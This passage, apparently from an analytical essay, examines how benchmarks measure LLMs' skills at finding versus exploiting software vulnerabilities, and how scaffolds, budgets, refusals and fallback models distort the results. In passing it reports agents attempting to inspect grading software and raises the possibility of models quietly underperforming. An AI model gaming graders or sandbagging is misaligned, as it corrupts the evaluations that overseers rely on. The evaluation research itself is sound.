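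Opus 5, released in July 2026, is a more informative case. Anthropic's system card says it improved on Opus 4.8 at identifying vulnerabilities but remained "substantially behind" Mythos 5 at exploiting them. According to SecurityWeek, Opus 5 identifies vulnerabilities at a rate close to that of Mythos 5. The two models are also close in general ability if Fable 5 is a fair stand-in for Mythos 5, since Opus 5 scores 161.6 on the general index and Fable 5 scores 162.5. The gap in exploitation despite these similarities is the best evidence here that general ability doesn't fully determine how well a model exploits vulnerabilities.

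The reason Opus 5 is behind the Mythos models is less clear. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic presents the gap as deliberate, because it avoided training Opus 5 directly on offensive cyber tasks. But Anthropic had said that it didn't explicitly train Mythos Preview for its security skills, and it described Mythos 5 as only modestly better than Mythos Preview on cyber tests. If neither Mythos model had offensive training, a lack of such training can't explain why Opus 5 is behind. Mythos 5 may have had such training, or the Mythos models may have some other advantage that the general index doesn't measure.

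### Training one skill and measuring the other

An experiment could show whether the two skills share something beyond general coding ability, which correlations can't. They do if training a model to detect flaws improves its ability to exploit them more than the same amount of ordinary coding practice would. Several studies have carried out part of this experiment using fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples.

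In *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to write exploits. The training set covered more than 4,500 publicly recorded vulnerabilities, each with an exploit that a stronger model had cleaned up and explained. In the test, the model wrote each exploit from a description of the flaw. GPT-5.2 then graded the exploit out of 26 by comparing it with a known one, but nobody ran the exploits.

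The average grade rose from 6.58 to 9.38 on 46 flaws that let an attacker run code on another machine. It fell from 13.53 to 10.18 on 22 path-traversal flaws, which let an attacker reach files outside the permitted folder. Chen and colleagues suggest that path-traversal attacks follow simple patterns that a model can memorise, while attacks that run code require longer reasoning.

Even the improvement may not be mainly in exploitation. Of the 2.8 points gained, 0.87 came from avoiding harmful side effects and 0.28 from better documentation. The score for targeting the flaw accurately rose only from 0.77 to 1.03 out of 5. OpenAI's o3 also scored higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on the same flaws, by 16.96 to 14.37, although o3's general index is about eight points lower. That difference could be real, or the grader could be rewarding presentation. Chen and colleagues didn't measure detection, so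 their study can't show whether it changed.

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling Lightweight Language Models for C/C++ Vulnerabilities*, trained models to detect vulnerabilities. Their system, FineSec, uses a large model such as GPT-4o to produce examples of vulnerable and repaired code with explanations, then fine-tunes smaller models on them. They compared seven models before and after this training and report that the fine-tuned models beat both their original versions and larger models at detection. They did not test whether the training also affected exploitation.

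Security training can also affect general ability, which would confound any comparison. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) checks for this by testing a small security model on ten general benchmarks as well as security ones. Any experiment of this kind should include that check, but it compares security ability with general ability and doesn't show how detection and exploitation differ.

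Some models from the previous section also had targeted training. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities, and the model led on a crash test but trailed on ExploitBench. There is no version of GLM-5.3 without that training to compare it with, so it's unclear whether the gap reflects limited transfer to exploitation. OpenAI did compare GPT-5.6-Cyber with the model it came from, but the extra training covered both finding and exploiting flaws, so the results can't show whether training in one skill improved the other.

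### Removing knowledge

*Capability-Gated Language Models* (2026) takes the reverse approach and tries to suppress a model's knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity by intervening in its internal layers. The intervention removed less capability in cybersecurity than in the other two fields.

One possible reason is that cybersecurity knowledge overlaps more with general ability, so removing it would do more general damage. The study tested this by measuring how closely losses on hazardous knowledge tracked losses on a broad test of academic knowledge. On this measure, cybersecurity differed from the average of biology and chemistry by only −0.032, with an interval from −0.129 to 0.053, so the test didn't support this explanation in its broad form. Much of the difference from biology arose because the model knew less about cybersecurity to begin with. On questions the model could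 answer beforehand, the intervention affected cybersecurity and biology about equally, and chemistry more.

These results measure only how well models answer questions. A model that can no longer answer questions about exploits could still work one out by experiment. The results also cover cybersecurity as a single field, so they can't show whether a model's ability to exploit vulnerabilities can be removed without also removing its ability to find them.

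### An experiment that would separate them

None of these studies trained or removed one skill and then measured both. A suitable experiment would start from a model that can already find some flaws and exploit some, so that scores aren't stuck at zero. Researchers would train one copy further in detection, another in writing exploits and a third in ordinary coding, using the same amount of computing for each. A fourth copy would get no extra training. The researchers would then test all four on the same new flaws, using an audit to measure detection and a one-day test, in which they run the exploits, to measure exploitation.

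Some invented results show how to read it:

| Extra training | Flaws found | Flaws exploited | General coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| Coding | 44% | 23% | 66% |
| Detection | 60% | 25% | 63% |
| Exploit writing | 52% | 45% | 63% |

The coding copy is the right baseline, because any extra practice with code may help a little. Detection training raised detection by 16 points more than coding practice did, but exploitation by only 2. Exploit training raised exploitation by 22 points more than coding practice did, and detection by 8. In this example, learning to exploit flaws also helps a model find them, with little benefit in the other direction. A developer could then train for detection at little risk. A correlation across models would not have shown this difference.

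Training examples that explain an exploit usually also explain where the flaw is and why the code is wrong, so they teach detection as well. The researchers could reduce this problem by using the same flaws to train both skills and leaving the explanation of the flaw out of the exploit examples. They should also repeat the training for each skill several times, because differences of a few points could be due to chance.

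A removal version of the experiment would try to erase exploit writing from one copy of the model and then test both skills. It would also need to retrain that copy briefly on a few exploits. If the copy regains the skill almost at once, the procedure had only hidden the knowledge, so an unchanged detection score wouldn't show that the two skills can be separated.

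## Controlling for scaffolds, budgets and refusals

The scaffold, the budget and the model's refusals all affect detection and exploitation scores, and each can affect one more than the other. That can create an apparent gap between the two skills where none exists, or hide a real one. For example, even a careful experiment that trained each skill separately would give misleading results if its exploitation test ran out of time more often than its detection test.

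In the rerun of EVMbench by Peng and colleagues, GPT-5.2 ranked 12th of 15 on detection and 8th on exploitation at low reasoning effort. At medium effort, it ranked 10th on detection and last on exploitation. Judging by these ranks, whether the model looks stronger at detection or exploitation depends on the effort setting.

### Running every model in every scaffold

Suppose two invented models, Knot and Dunlin, have the same skills. In a plain scaffold, each finds 50 of 100 flaws and exploits 20. A scaffold with a debugger raises these numbers to 52 and 40, because a debugger helps far more with building an attack than with reading code. If a tester runs Knot only in the plain scaffold and Dunlin only in the one with the debugger, the models look about equal at detection, but Dunlin looks twice as good at exploitation.

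The effect of a scaffold on the gap is

change in gap = change in exploitation score − change in detection score

which is 20 − 2 = 18 points here.

A crossed design avoids this mistake. Every model runs in every scaffold on both tasks, with the same flaws and budget. The tester can then compare models within one scaffold and see whether a scaffold suits some models better than others. The drawback is the number of runs required. Five models, three scaffolds and two tasks make 30 combinations, and each needs several runs.

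Wiz's *Cyber Model Arena*, a leaderboard from a cloud security company, comes closest in scale. It runs models from several companies both in Claude Code and in ADK React, a simple loop with a single command-line tool. Wiz's *Introducing AI Cyber Model Arena* says this grid is meant to separate the agent's effect from the model's. But the leaderboard's largest category, with 221 code challenges, combines identifying the cause of a flaw and exploiting known flaws in one score, so the grid can't show how a scaffold changes the gap between the two skills.

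The other benchmarks cross only a few models with scaffolds, and usually on one task:

| Benchmark | Models run in two scaffolds | Detection | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVMbench rerun | Three | Yes | One scaffold per model |
| BountyBench | o3, and almost Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Only with a working attack | Yes |
| CyberGym-E2E | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Only with a crash | No, patching instead |
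| ExploitBench | GPT-5.5 | No, the model gets the patch | Yes |
| Cyber Model Arena | Many | Mixed with exploitation | Mixed with detection |

### How much a scaffold changes

Peng and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four effort settings of GPT-5.3-Codex on Detect, both in the companies' own scaffolds and in the open-source OpenCode. Scores were higher with OpenCode in five of the six comparisons, by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points, and 1.7 points lower in the other. A five-point gain would move a configuration several places up the ranking, but it is only six of the 120 flaws, and most configurations had a single run. If the scaffolds were equally good, OpenCode would still score higher in at least five of six comparisons about 11% of the time.

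Peng and colleagues didn't repeat these comparisons on Exploit, so it is unknown whether OpenCode would change the gap. This uncertainty matters most for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which ran only in OpenCode, but its similar gap on CyberChainBench suggests that the scaffold doesn't fully explain the gap.

BountyBench tested one model, OpenAI's o3, in two scaffolds on every task. Moving o3 from the simple C-Agent scaffold to Codex CLI raised its Exploit score by 10 points, its Detect score by 12.5 and its Patch score by 55. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 10 points lower on Exploit and 27.5 points higher on Patch in Anthropic's own scaffold than in C-Agent, though the comparison isn't exact because the C-Agent version used the model's thinking mode. Ten points is only four of the 40 flaws, so the differences on Exploit may be luck, but the differences on Patch are too large for that. They show that a scaffold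 can greatly change a model's score on one security task and barely change its score on another.

Whether a scaffold has widened a gap can depend on the scale. In CyberGym-E2E, Shi and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code and in OpenHands, an open-source scaffold:

| Task | Claude Code | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Crash the program without hints | 18.1% | 9.3% |
| Patch a flaw, given a crashing input | 77.4% | 68.9% |

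The model's success rate was lower in OpenHands than in Claude Code by similar amounts on both tasks, 8.8 percentage points for crashes and 8.5 for patches. But the model produced half as many crashes in OpenHands and only a ninth fewer patches. The odds of success were 2.2 times as high in Claude Code for crashes and 1.5 times as high for patches, so the scaffold mattered more for crashes by that measure too.

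Shi and colleagues trace the difference to how the scaffolds read code. OpenHands tends to load entire files into the model's memory, while Claude Code searches for the relevant lines. Every run had a limit of $10, so a scaffold that reads more than it needs to has less money left for the rest of the task. The budget limit therefore explains some of the difference between the scaffolds.

The same is probably true of the largest scaffold effect on Wiz's leaderboard. Claude Sonnet 5 scores 59.3% overall in Claude Code and 42% in ADK React, but the difference varies greatly between categories:

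| Category | Claude Code | ADK React |
|---|---|---|
| Code vulnerabilities | 36.3% | 14.3% |
| API security | 76.5% | 77.2% |
| Web challenges | 67.8% | 29.9% |
| Cloud security | 56.5% | 46.4% |

The scaffold made no apparent difference in API security, but it did in other categories. In ADK React, the model used about 42 minutes of running time for each challenge it solved, compared with 14 minutes in Claude Code. Wiz stops each run after 1,000 seconds, so many of the ADK React runs probably ran out of time. The scaffold matters less for other models. For example, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scores 77.2% in ADK React and 77% in Google's own Antigravity.

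On ExploitBench, messages sent to the model during a run could change which model looked best. Lee and Brumley tested this in a separate "coaching" arm, in which the scaffold sent reminders, such as how many turns remained. With coaching, the number of V8 flaws on which GPT-5.5 gained some control inside the sandbox rose from 13 to 22, while the number for Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8. GPT-5.5 therefore replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the leading public model at this tier.

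The coaching messages may have contributed little to Gemini 3.1 Pro's fall. In the coaching arm, about three times as many of its runs ended early because Google's service returned errors. Coaching made little difference to Mythos Preview, whose count at this tier rose from 35 to 37 while its count for code execution fell from 18 to 16.

OpenAI's Codex CLI, without the coaching, also raised GPT-5.5's count from 13 to 20, at about $10 a run compared with $51 in the plain scaffold. All of these changes are much smaller than the gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview in code execution, so scaffolds can't explain that gap.

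### A scaffold that can do only one of the tasks

AISLE, which ran the isolated-code test of the FreeBSD overflow, later built a scaffold that can detect flaws but can't exploit them. In *System Over Model*, Fort describes how the scaffold passes every file of a program to a small model. The model writes notes on where outside data enters the file, looks for flaws in a second step, then reviews each suspected flaw several times. The model can search the rest of the code for text, but it can't run anything.

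AISLE used this pipeline with GPT-5.4 nano, OpenAI's smallest model at the time, to scan about 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel. Hundreds of suspected flaws remained after the review. AISLE examined the 30 to 40 highest-ranked and found several real bugs, including a memory error that seems to have been there for 26 years. The company's experiments that weekend cost less than $100 in total.

This partly answers the objection that AISLE's earlier test removed the need to search, because this time nobody told the model where to look in the kernel. However, AISLE didn't check most of the surviving reports, so the false positive rate is unknown.

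The pipeline also changed how well individual models rejected false alarms. In the earlier test, GPT-OSS-20b always found the FreeBSD overflow but also always flagged the patched version as vulnerable. In the pipeline, it found the overflow in two of three runs and correctly judged the patched version safe every time. The model itself was the same in both tests, though three runs is a small sample.

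A tester who ran GPT-OSS-20b in this pipeline on both tasks would record reasonable detection and no exploitation. The exploitation score would be zero whatever the model's ability, because an agent that can't run code can't test an attack.

A scaffold can also fail to record a correct answer. GPT-5.4 nano often didn't format its reports as instructed, and Fort says AISLE had to write a lot of code to read them. A stricter program would have counted those reports as failures.

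Scores also depend on what the scaffold tells a model about the test environment. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, tested the effect of telling a model how to build and test the project it has to repair. On C and C++ projects, these instructions raised the share of patches that stopped the original crash by about 20%. The effect was far smaller on Go and Rust projects, which are mostly built the same way. Nobody has run the same experiment on detection and exploitation, but missing instructions would probably widen the gap between them, because writing an exploit depends on a working build much more than reading code does.

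### Cost, time and turn limits

A budget limit mainly lowers scores on whichever task takes longer. In CyberGym-E2E, that task is finding and triggering a flaw without hints. Claude Opus 4.6 crashed the program in 39.7% of cases with a limit of $10 per flaw and in 66.3% without it. On the patch-only task, the limit made almost no difference (84.1% with it and 85.8% without). The gap between the two tasks was 44 points with the limit and 20 without it, so the limit accounted for more than half of the 44-point gap.

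This weakens Shi and colleagues' conclusion that discovery is the main bottleneck. Without the limit, discovery was still harder than patching, but by much less. The limit also affected the comparison between models. With the $10 limit, GPT-5.4 caused a crash in 67.9% of cases, which is far more than Opus 4.6 managed with the same limit but only slightly more than it managed with no limit.

A limit in dollars favours models that charge less for each word they process. On an earlier set of 615 flaws, the share that each model both found and fixed depended on the limit as follows:

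| Limit per flaw | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.4% | 4.4% | 4.7% |
| $2 | 2.0% | 8.1% | 11.9% |
| $5 | 11.0% | 14.5% | 17.4% |
| $10 | 19.2% | 20.7% | 22.6% |
| None | 34.1% | not tested | not tested |

With a $1 limit, Gemini 3 Pro looks more than ten times as good as Opus 4.5. With a $10 limit, the two are close, and more than half of Opus 4.5's runs still hit the limit. These numbers matter to a buyer with a fixed budget, but they are a poor measure of what each model can do.

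Lee and Brumley found that connecting directly to the model companies instead of through an intermediary halved the cost of their runs without changing the scores, because the direct connection let the models reuse text they had already processed. With a fixed dollar limit, the same model would have done about twice as much work on the cheaper connection.

Time limits have a similar problem, because they make a slow service look like a weak model. On ExploitBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.1 both needed about 140 turns on average to reach the faulty code. GLM 5.1 took about half an hour, while Gemini 3.1 Pro took nearly four hours, mostly because of a few extremely slow runs. A two-hour limit like ExploitGym's would have cut those runs short.

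García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, doubled CyberGym's time limit to two hours because the shorter limit cut off their slowest models most often, which would have biased their comparison of model sizes. They tested 12 versions of small models that run on one graphics card, using ten flaws and giving the models a description of each. In almost every run they examined, including the failures, the model named the vulnerable function and correctly explained what was wrong. The successful runs were those in which the model turned its explanation into a working input.

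This suggests that a tight time limit would lower a model's crash score much more than its ability to explain the flaw, since the explanation comes early and the working input takes repeated attempts. (The description made the explanation easier, so the contrast might be weaker in a zero-day test.)

Lee and Brumley limit turns instead of money or time, because they consider a turn the same unit of effort for every model. A turn limit is fairer than a time limit, but the amount of text models wrote per turn varied about threefold, so a model that reasons at length before each action gets more out of 300 turns than one that acts quickly.

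A turn limit can also create a gap by itself. On the flaws where Mythos Preview achieved code execution, it usually had control inside the sandbox by turn 60 and finished the attack between turns 110 and 200. A limit of 100 turns would have kept most of its lower-tier scores but removed nearly all of its complete exploits.

Reasoning effort is also a budget. In the EVMbench rerun, GPT-5.2 detected five more flaws at the highest effort than at the lowest, while its exploitation score fell. But GPT-5.3-Codex detected more flaws at low effort than at high effort, and exploited about equally well at both. Each setting was run only once, so these differences are probably mostly luck.

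Limits can also affect results on detection tests. Some audits in the EVMbench rerun ran out of time before the model submitted a report. Opus 4.5 has results for 35 of the 40 projects in OpenCode and 38 in Claude Code, yet it detected more flaws in OpenCode.

### Models that stop before the limit

Many runs end because the model decides that it has finished or can't go further. A larger budget helps in these runs only if the model keeps working.

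*Stopping Is Not the Limit* (Kang, Gwon and Park, 2026) measured the effect of early stopping on ExploitBench, using two open-weight models and a limit of 2,000 turns. Under the benchmark's original rule, which lets a run end when the model stops, more than 90% of runs ended with turns left over. When the models continued past their own stopping points, they demonstrated more capabilities.

The largest reported change was for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, on the 21 flaws where Mythos Preview had achieved code execution. Its coverage, the average share of ExploitBench's 16 capabilities that it demonstrated in at least one of three runs, rose from 32.4% to 67.0% with no change to the model's weights. Kang and colleagues also changed other parts of the scaffold, so persistence doesn't account for the whole increase.

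Kang and colleagues point out that MiMo-V2.6-Pro's 67.0% is higher than the 58.6% they calculated for GPT-5.5 from ExploitBench's published results. But GPT-5.5 had only 300 turns, so the comparison doesn't show that MiMo-V2.6-Pro is the better exploiter. Extra turns become less useful as a run goes on. The other model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gained an average of 1.57 capabilities between turns 101 and 200 but 0.04 between turns 501 and 600.

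The result weakens Lee and Brumley's argument that leftover turns show the turn limit wasn't the main obstacle for the public models. A model may have turns left because it gave up on something it could have done. MiMo-V2.6-Pro later achieved about one in seven of the capabilities it had declared impossible. The same doubt applies to the ExploitGym runs that Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave up early.

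Early stopping can also lower detection scores, as it did on EVMbench's Detect task. It could therefore widen or narrow the gap between detection and exploitation scores. Kang and colleagues tested only exploitation, so their results can't show which score it lowers more.

### Refusals

Developers train many models to decline requests that could help an attacker, and some also add separate filters. A model that answers detection requests but declines exploit requests will look as if it can find flaws but not exploit them, even if it can do both.

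Suppose an invented model, Siskin, finds 60 of 100 flaws and never refuses a detection request. On the exploitation test, it refuses to attack 55 of the flaws, attempts the other 45 and succeeds on 18. There are several ways to score this:

| Treatment of refusals | Exploitation score |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 18% |
| Leave out the refused flaws | 40% |
| Report the possible range | 18% to 73% |

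The top of the range assumes that Siskin could have exploited every flaw it refused to attack:

observed success rate ≤ success rate without refusals ≤ observed success rate + refusal rate

Counting refusals as failures is the right way to measure what the public can do with Siskin, but a poor way to measure its skill. Leaving out the refused flaws gives a good estimate of skill only if refusals are unrelated to difficulty. A model might refuse mainly the most serious flaws, which could be harder or easier to exploit than the rest. If the range is as wide as Siskin's, the test can't show whether the model is worse at exploiting flaws than at finding them.

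Zhang and colleagues report that o3 refused 14.1% of the time on BountyBench in Codex CLI but 0.37% in C-Agent, so a refusal rate describes a model and scaffold together. OpenAI's o4-mini refused 11.2% of the time in Codex CLI, and the other five agents didn't refuse at all.

Many of the refusals may have happened on BountyBench's Detect task, which also requires a working attack. Of the two Codex CLI agents' final Detect attempts, 20 of 80 lasted 30 seconds or less, compared with 2 of 80 on Exploit. One of Claude Code's Detect runs was just as short, and that agent never refused, so not every short run is a refusal. But if most of them were, refusals lowered the Codex CLI agents' detection scores more than their exploitation scores.

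Refusals were a bigger problem on some tests in late 2026. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026) gives every model the same scaffold and 100 simulated web applications to attack without seeing the code. It leaves a configuration out of its ranking if refusals stopped it on more than 10 applications. In November, this rule excluded 11 of the 31 configurations. Of the remaining 20, only GPT-5.6 Sol had refused, and only once.

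This rule keeps refusals from counting as low ability, but the remaining models aren't a random sample. Companies have the most reason to restrict their strongest models, and the ranking omits GPT-6 Astra and all of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. A correlation across the ranked models would therefore leave out some of the most informative cases.

A model can also do badly without refusing. Claude Haiku 5.5 has no recorded refusals on BB Arena, but it fully solved none of the applications. It spent an average of two and a half minutes on each, while most of the other ranked models spent more than twenty. Haiku may have lacked the skill or given up, and the only way to tell would be to read its runs.

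Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) counts refusals as failures. It has 60 tasks in which a model must crash a program without being given a description of the flaw, and 56 in which it must patch a flaw. In November, GPT-6 Astra scored 41.07% and ranked 45th of 48, while GPT-6 Sol scored 77.98% and ranked second.

GPT-6 Astra's score almost certainly doesn't reflect what it can do. The totals fit a plain average of the two kinds of task, and a model with 46 correct patches and no crashes would score 41.07%, as GPT-6 Astra did. Fifteen crashes and 32 patches would give the same total, but the six lowest totals on the leaderboard all fit a crash score of zero, which would be a strange coincidence otherwise. OpenAI reports that the same model succeeded 85.4% of the time on SEC-bench Pro, another crash test. Most likely, GPT-6 Astra or a filter around it declined the crash tasks and accepted the patching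 tasks. Some of the other zeros may come from models that can't do the crash tasks, and the total score doesn't distinguish inability from refusal.

Claude Opus 5.5 has two entries on the leaderboard. It scored 55.36% in its ordinary form and 74.58% in an entry labelled "CVP", presumably a form of access for verified security users. Judging by the totals, the CVP entry seems to have crashed 22 more programs but patched only one more flaw. If so, nearly all of the difference came from tasks that require an attack. Testing through approved access is the most direct way to tell a refusal from a lack of skill, but few outside testers can get such access for every model.

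Testers can also look for refusals after the runs finish. Lee and Brumley used a program to search every finished ExploitBench run for typical refusals and other problems, and they read a sample of the runs themselves. The main problems they report were attacks with fixed memory addresses and attempts to inspect the grading software, not refusals. Open refusals are therefore unlikely to be the main reason the public models scored low on ExploitBench, though a model that made little effort without saying so would be harder to detect.

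### When a weaker model answers

Some companies send risky requests to a weaker model, known as a fallback, instead of refusing them. The tester then gets a reasonable-looking attempt from a model they didn't mean to test.

Suppose an invented model can exploit 40% of flaws and its fallback can exploit 5%. If the company reroutes 80% of exploit requests, chosen without regard to difficulty, the test will record

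0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 5% = 12%

If the company doesn't reroute detection requests, the stronger model will produce the entire detection score, while the fallback model will produce most of the exploitation score. Part of the apparent gap between the two skills would then come from the difference between the models.

Vals AI marks results that a fallback affected, names the model that responded, and offers a second score that counts rerouted tasks as failures. In the example, that score would be 8%. This is even further from the true 40% than 12% is, but its meaning is clearer because it includes only successes by the model the tester requested. The stronger model's real success rate must be between 8% and 88%.

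Rerouting can also distort comparisons between model generations. If a company began rerouting exploit requests when it released a new model, the new model could seem worse at exploitation than the old one, but better at detection.

### A checklist for a reported gap

1. Did the same version of the model take both tests, on the same flaws and in the same scaffold?
2. Could the scaffold do both tasks? An agent that can't run code can't test an exploit.
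3. Does the gap remain in a second scaffold?
4. How many runs did each configuration have, and is the gap larger than the differences between runs?
5. What ended the failed runs: the limit, the model's own decision, a refusal or a technical fault?
6. Are there scores for at least two budgets, and does the gap shrink with the larger one?
7. How often did the model refuse on each task, and did the tester count refusals as failures or leave them out?
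8. Did another model answer any of the requests?
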